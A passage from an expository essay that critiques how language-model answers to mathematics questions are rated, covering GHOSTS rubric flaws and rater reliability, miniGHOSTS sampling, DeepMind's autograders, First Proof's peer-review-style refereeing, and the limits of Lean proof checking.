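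A missed edge case (e5_3) shows the problem more clearly. Suppose we ask a model whether n² ≥ n for every integer n ≥ 0. It answers yes, because multiplying n ≥ 1 by n gives n² ≥ n. It has overlooked n = 0, but both sides are then 0, so the answer is right and one more line completes the proof. Now suppose we ask whether n² > n for every integer n ≥ 1. The model again answers yes, because multiplying n > 1 by n gives n² > n. It has overlooked n = 1, where both sides are 1, so the correct answer is no.

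The first answer deserves a 4 and the second a 2, although both have the same gap and the same code. A rater could add e2 to the second because its conclusion is false. But e2 also covers a single slightly vague remark, so no fixed rule based on e5_3 and e2 could reliably identify a fatal error. Counting the codes would not help either, because the single mistake about the square has three codes.

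One remedy would be to mark each error as minor or fatal. This would bring back some of the judgement the proposal was meant to remove. However, the rater would be judging the effect of one named error at a time, and a second rater could check that judgement more easily than a score for the whole answer.

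## Reliability, cost and larger scale

In GHOSTS, one person normally rated each answer. At the end of the project, Frieder and colleagues drew fewer than ten answers at random from each dataset and asked a second assessor to review the ratings. If the second assessor objected, the original rater looked at the answer again. "Dataset" could mean either one of the six groups or one of the 17 files, so the second assessors reviewed at most 54 ratings in the first case or 153 in the second, about 3 or 9 per cent of the 1,636 ratings.

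The paper reports no figure for rater agreement, and this check could not have produced a reliable one, because someone who sees a 3 next to an answer may accept it even if they would have given a 4 themselves. Two people would have to rate the same answers independently, and their agreement would then have to be corrected for chance. On the olympiad problems, three quarters of the ratings were 2. Two raters who assigned ratings at random in these proportions would agree on at least 56 per cent of the answers (0.75 × 0.75). Agreement of 80 per cent on these problems would be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

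The team's other checks were for clerical errors. Software searched for missing timestamps and codes in the wrong field, and flagged prompts of unusual length for someone to inspect. These checks were sensible because the team had copied many answers from the ChatGPT website by hand, but they would not catch a mathematical mistake.

### Mistakes in the paper

The rubric illustrates two of the error codes with the prime divisors of 30030, which a footnote lists as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. The list omits 13, which makes one of the examples wrong. The rubric gives "2, 3, 5, 7, 13" as an answer with a few wrong statements (e2), but all five numbers are prime divisors of 30030. The answer's only error is omitting 11, so it should be coded as missing information (e1). Raters worked from this text, though a mathematician would probably have understood the purpose of e2 anyway.

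The second mistake concerns an answer. ChatGPT had to complete a solution that counts the values of x between 0 and 24π, endpoints excluded, for which cos(x/4) = cos x. The question supplied the step

−2 sin(5x/8) sin(3x/8) = 0.

One of the two sines must be zero, so x = 8nπ/5 or x = 8nπ/3 for a whole number n. The first formula gives 14 values in the interval (n = 1 to 14) and the second gives 8 (n = 1 to 8). Both lists contain 8π and 16π, so there are 14 + 8 − 2 = 20 solutions.

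ChatGPT derived both formulas correctly but listed only five values from the first and three from the second, and gave the total as 8. It counted 8π twice, as 40π/5 and as 24π/3, so it found only seven different solutions. Frieder and colleagues nevertheless list this among the three best answers in its group. The July 2023 preprint and the conference version both contain this mistake and the one about 30030. The appendix does not include ratings, so the mistake may be in the rating or only in the choice of examples.

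Answer matching would have caught this error by comparing 8 with 20. In the perpendicular lines example, it would have missed the worthless argument because the final answer was correct. When a question has a short answer, using both methods and rechecking any answer on which they disagree takes almost no extra work.

A third mistake, which is easier to miss, occurs in a textbook exercise on proving that the intersection of a family of topologies is a topology. A topology on X is a collection of subsets of X, called open sets, that contains X and the empty set. Any union of open sets must be open, but only intersections of *finitely many* have to be. ChatGPT's proof includes the false statement that the intersection of any collection of open sets is open. On the real line, for example, the open intervals (−1/n, 1/n) for n = 1, 2, 3, … have only the point 0 in common, and a single point is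 not an open set. Inserting the word "finite" repairs the proof, but under the rubric a false statement should rule out a 5. This answer, too, is among the three best in its group, perhaps because a rater who knows the definition well reads the missing word into the text.

### The authors' defence

Frieder and his co-authors concede that their checks were not exhaustive, but consider them the most feasible within "a fixed time budget". They also acknowledge that raters sometimes disagreed fundamentally about what rating an answer deserved, and that the usual remedy is to have several people rate each answer. They preferred to spend the time on a larger dataset and expected diminishing returns from repeated ratings.

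This is a reasonable defence of the main comparisons, since a few rating errors would not change the finding that GPT-4 did much better than ChatGPT. But the team could have measured rater agreement without rating everything twice. A second, independent rating of GPT-4's 170 answers would have been enough, and would have added about a tenth to the number of ratings.

Frieder and colleagues also argue that their conclusions are robust because every file has at least ten ratings. Averaging reduces the effect of random slips, but it does not correct for a consistently strict rater who rated the whole file.

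The raters probably also knew which model they were rating, since the authors entered the prompts themselves and evaluated the models in stages as OpenAI released them. Anyone who expected GPT-4 to be better could have rated it more leniently. *MathArena* avoids this problem by not telling its graders which model wrote a proof.

### What a rating costs

The total of 1,636 ratings comes from (709 + 24) × 2 + 170, where 24 is the number of reworded olympiad problems and 2 is the number of ChatGPT versions. Frieder and colleagues estimate that the work, including devising the questions, took several hundred person-hours. If that means 300 to 500 hours, each rating took 11 to 18 minutes on average, or 8 to 14 minutes if a quarter of the time went into the questions. These averages cover very different tasks, since checking the name of a mathematical object takes much less time than checking a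 proof.

The raters received no payment beyond their normal salaries. The ratings therefore cost the project little, but repeating them with hired mathematicians would not be cheap. At 11 minutes per rating, rating a new model would take about 130 hours on all of GHOSTS, 31 hours on miniGHOSTS, and less than three hours on the set of 14 questions for quick checks.

### How miniGHOSTS was chosen

The ten miniGHOSTS questions from each file roughly match the whole file in both the average and the spread of the 30 January version's ratings. The team chose among the matching sets by hand to get a good variety of mathematics. The smallest file has 15 questions and only 3,003 possible sets of ten, but the 100 integrals have about 17 trillion. The search cannot have covered all of those, and the team describes the method as a heuristic.

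The match holds only for the model the team used to make it. Suppose a file contains 20 calculations and 20 definitions, and the old model gets a 3 on every question. Any ten questions then match the file's scores perfectly, even if all ten are calculations. A new model that is good at definitions and bad at calculations would get a misleadingly low score on those ten calculations. Frieder and colleagues therefore recommend miniGHOSTS for comparing a model with the 30 January version and advise against using it to measure absolute ability.

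An average of ten ratings is also very uncertain. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. GPT-4 averaged 3.50 on ten integrals with a standard deviation of 1.43, which gives

1.43 / √10 ≈ 0.45.

A 95 per cent confidence interval for such a small sample extends about one point either way, from roughly 2.5 to 4.5. GPT-4 scored exactly the pass mark on this file, so its true score could be a clear fail or a comfortable pass. The interval extends less than 0.2 either way for the 9 January version of ChatGPT, which answered all 100 integrals, and for GPT-4's overall average, which is based on 170 ratings. So miniGHOSTS is large enough to compare models overall but too small to show in which files a model passes. These calculations treat the questions as random samples and ignore mistakes by raters.

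### Autograders

Rating outputs by hand becomes impractical when developers want to test dozens of versions of a model. In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder and colleagues list the lack of trusted automatic evaluation among the main defects of existing datasets. They complain that benchmarks typically check a final answer, rely on an imperfect autograder, or offer no automatic evaluation.

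Frieder has accepted the first of these compromises in the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, which he manages and whose progress prizes score final answers. A competition has good reasons for this, since scoring must be fast and entrants should not be able to dispute it. But the choice affects what people build. Frieder and colleagues note that Numina, the team that won the first progress prize, used a model that turned mathematical questions into executable Python code. Such a program can find the right number without producing anything a mathematician would accept as a proof.

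The most detailed evidence on autograders comes from Google DeepMind's *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which presents benchmarks at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers used a language model to check whether final answers were equivalent to the stored ones, for instance whether "all real numbers except −4" matches an answer in interval notation. The model agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 answers.

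Proofs are harder to grade. To grade them, the autograder received the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Human experts and the autograder each graded 840 proofs by 14 publicly available models on a scale of 0 to 7 points. Their average scores correlated at 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. For 170 internal systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87.

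These figures measure how well the autograder ranks models, which it can do well while often misjudging single proofs. Suppose its score for every proof is wrong by two points, up or down at random. Its average over 30 proofs will typically be off by only 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. The public models' averages on the harder problems ranged from 0.2 points to more than 2, and the best system in the study reached 4.6, so the ranking would still be roughly right. A constant bias also doesn't change a correlation, so an autograder whose averages were all one point higher than the experts' would still correlate perfectly with them.

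IMO-GradingBench, another part of the set, tests the grading of single proofs. It consists of 1,000 proofs graded by human experts. Luong and colleagues sorted the proofs into four categories of roughly equal size: correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. A model is given only the problem and the proof and names the category. Guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 54 per cent of the time. The model with the smallest average error was off by about 1.3 points out of 7.

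The conditions differ because the models in this test had no reference solution or guidelines, and because averaging did not hide their mistakes. The results therefore do not show how much a reference solution and guidelines help, although they plausibly help a lot. They play the same role as the full solutions that Frieder's team wrote for the 14 quick-check questions.

The graders in these tests were models from 2025. Current models are much stronger, so the figures do not show the limits of automated grading. The kinds of mistake are perhaps more informative. Luong and colleagues found that their autograder sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct solutions for being unconventional. The second fault matters most for new mathematics, where a good proof may differ greatly from the reference solution. They used human grades for their main results on proofs, and describe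 human experts as "both costly and difficult to source".

### Refereeing research problems

First Proof, a project led by mathematicians at four American universities, took the opposite approach and spent far more human time on each answer. Its first batch of ten research problems, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Anyone could try the problems, and participants discussed the solutions online. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second batch's procedure, which was modelled on peer review at a mathematics journal.

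The problems came from mathematicians who had solved them but not published the solutions. The contributors agreed not to discuss them with AI systems unless an arrangement prevented the provider from keeping the data. This addresses the worry that a model has already seen the answer. An expert refereed each human solution before the test. A similar check might have caught the missing 13 in the GHOSTS rubric.

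The organisers ran four AI systems themselves and obtained 39 solutions, one fewer than planned because of a technical fault. They replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and recruited 30 expert referees, three for each problem. Two or three referees read each solution, and an editorial board turned their reports into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two verdicts counted as passes. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

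Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The organisers told them to imagine that a mathematician who knew the field had corrected the error. The revision was minor if the referee would trust the correction without checking it. This rule is more precise than "mostly correct", the GHOSTS description of a 4. It also separates the seriousness of a mistake from the number of mistakes, which the error codes could not do. Bad writing or missing citations alone could not lower a correct solution's rating below minor revisions.

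Such careful refereeing takes a lot of time. The referees met at Harvard for two days. If all 30 worked eight hours each day, they spent 480 hours on 39 solutions, or about 12 hours per solution, compared with the 11 to 18 minutes estimated for GHOSTS. But these solutions were more advanced and much longer, at up to 12 pages.

First Proof gives each referee modest research funding. Part of First Proof's money comes from unrestricted donations by Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was one of the systems tested. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but the anonymous solutions and the decision to publish every referee report limit it, and the editors receive no pay from the donations.

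The reports also suggest why short readings are risky. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Some relied on unspecified "standard arguments" for a crucial step, or cited papers that did not contain the result. A reader with ten minutes would see many correct details and could easily miss the gap.

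### What formal proof checking settles

Software can check that every step of a proof in a formal language such as Lean follows from the axioms and definitions, so no rater has to confirm the logic. The software gives the same result each time. It would have rejected ChatGPT's claim about intersections of open sets, even if the rest of the proof looked familiar. Frieder and colleagues consider this kind of checking a safe and easy way to automate evaluation.

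A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question's intended meaning. In the cosine problem, the interval excludes 0 and 24π. If someone accidentally included them when translating the problem into Lean, the number of solutions would rise from 20 to 22, since both endpoints satisfy the equation. The software would accept a valid proof that there are 22 solutions without warning. Someone also has to judge whether the chosen definitions fit the question, because formal libraries often contain several versions of one concept, such as a graph.

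Some questions have no fixed statement to prove. One First Proof problem is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality holds. The contributors' solution proves it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, although they think it might hold up to 1/3. Software can check a proof for either range, but a mathematician has to decide how good an answer the smaller range is. Lean is even less able to check answers to the GHOSTS questions that ask for an overview of a field.

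Formal checking also gives no partial credit. A proof with one small gap fails, just as a worthless one does, whereas a First Proof referee could pass the one with the gap, with minor revisions. This difference is important to someone who wants help with a proof.

A formal check also does not assess originality or credit. The three systems that solved First Proof's second problem, about a variant of the paper Möbius band, all adapted the proof of a related theorem that the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, had already published. Several solutions followed the wording of his paper, in places line by line, and reused its labels without citing it. A formal version of the same argument would pass the checker, although Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a human who submitted such a solution would have faced a charge of plagiarism.
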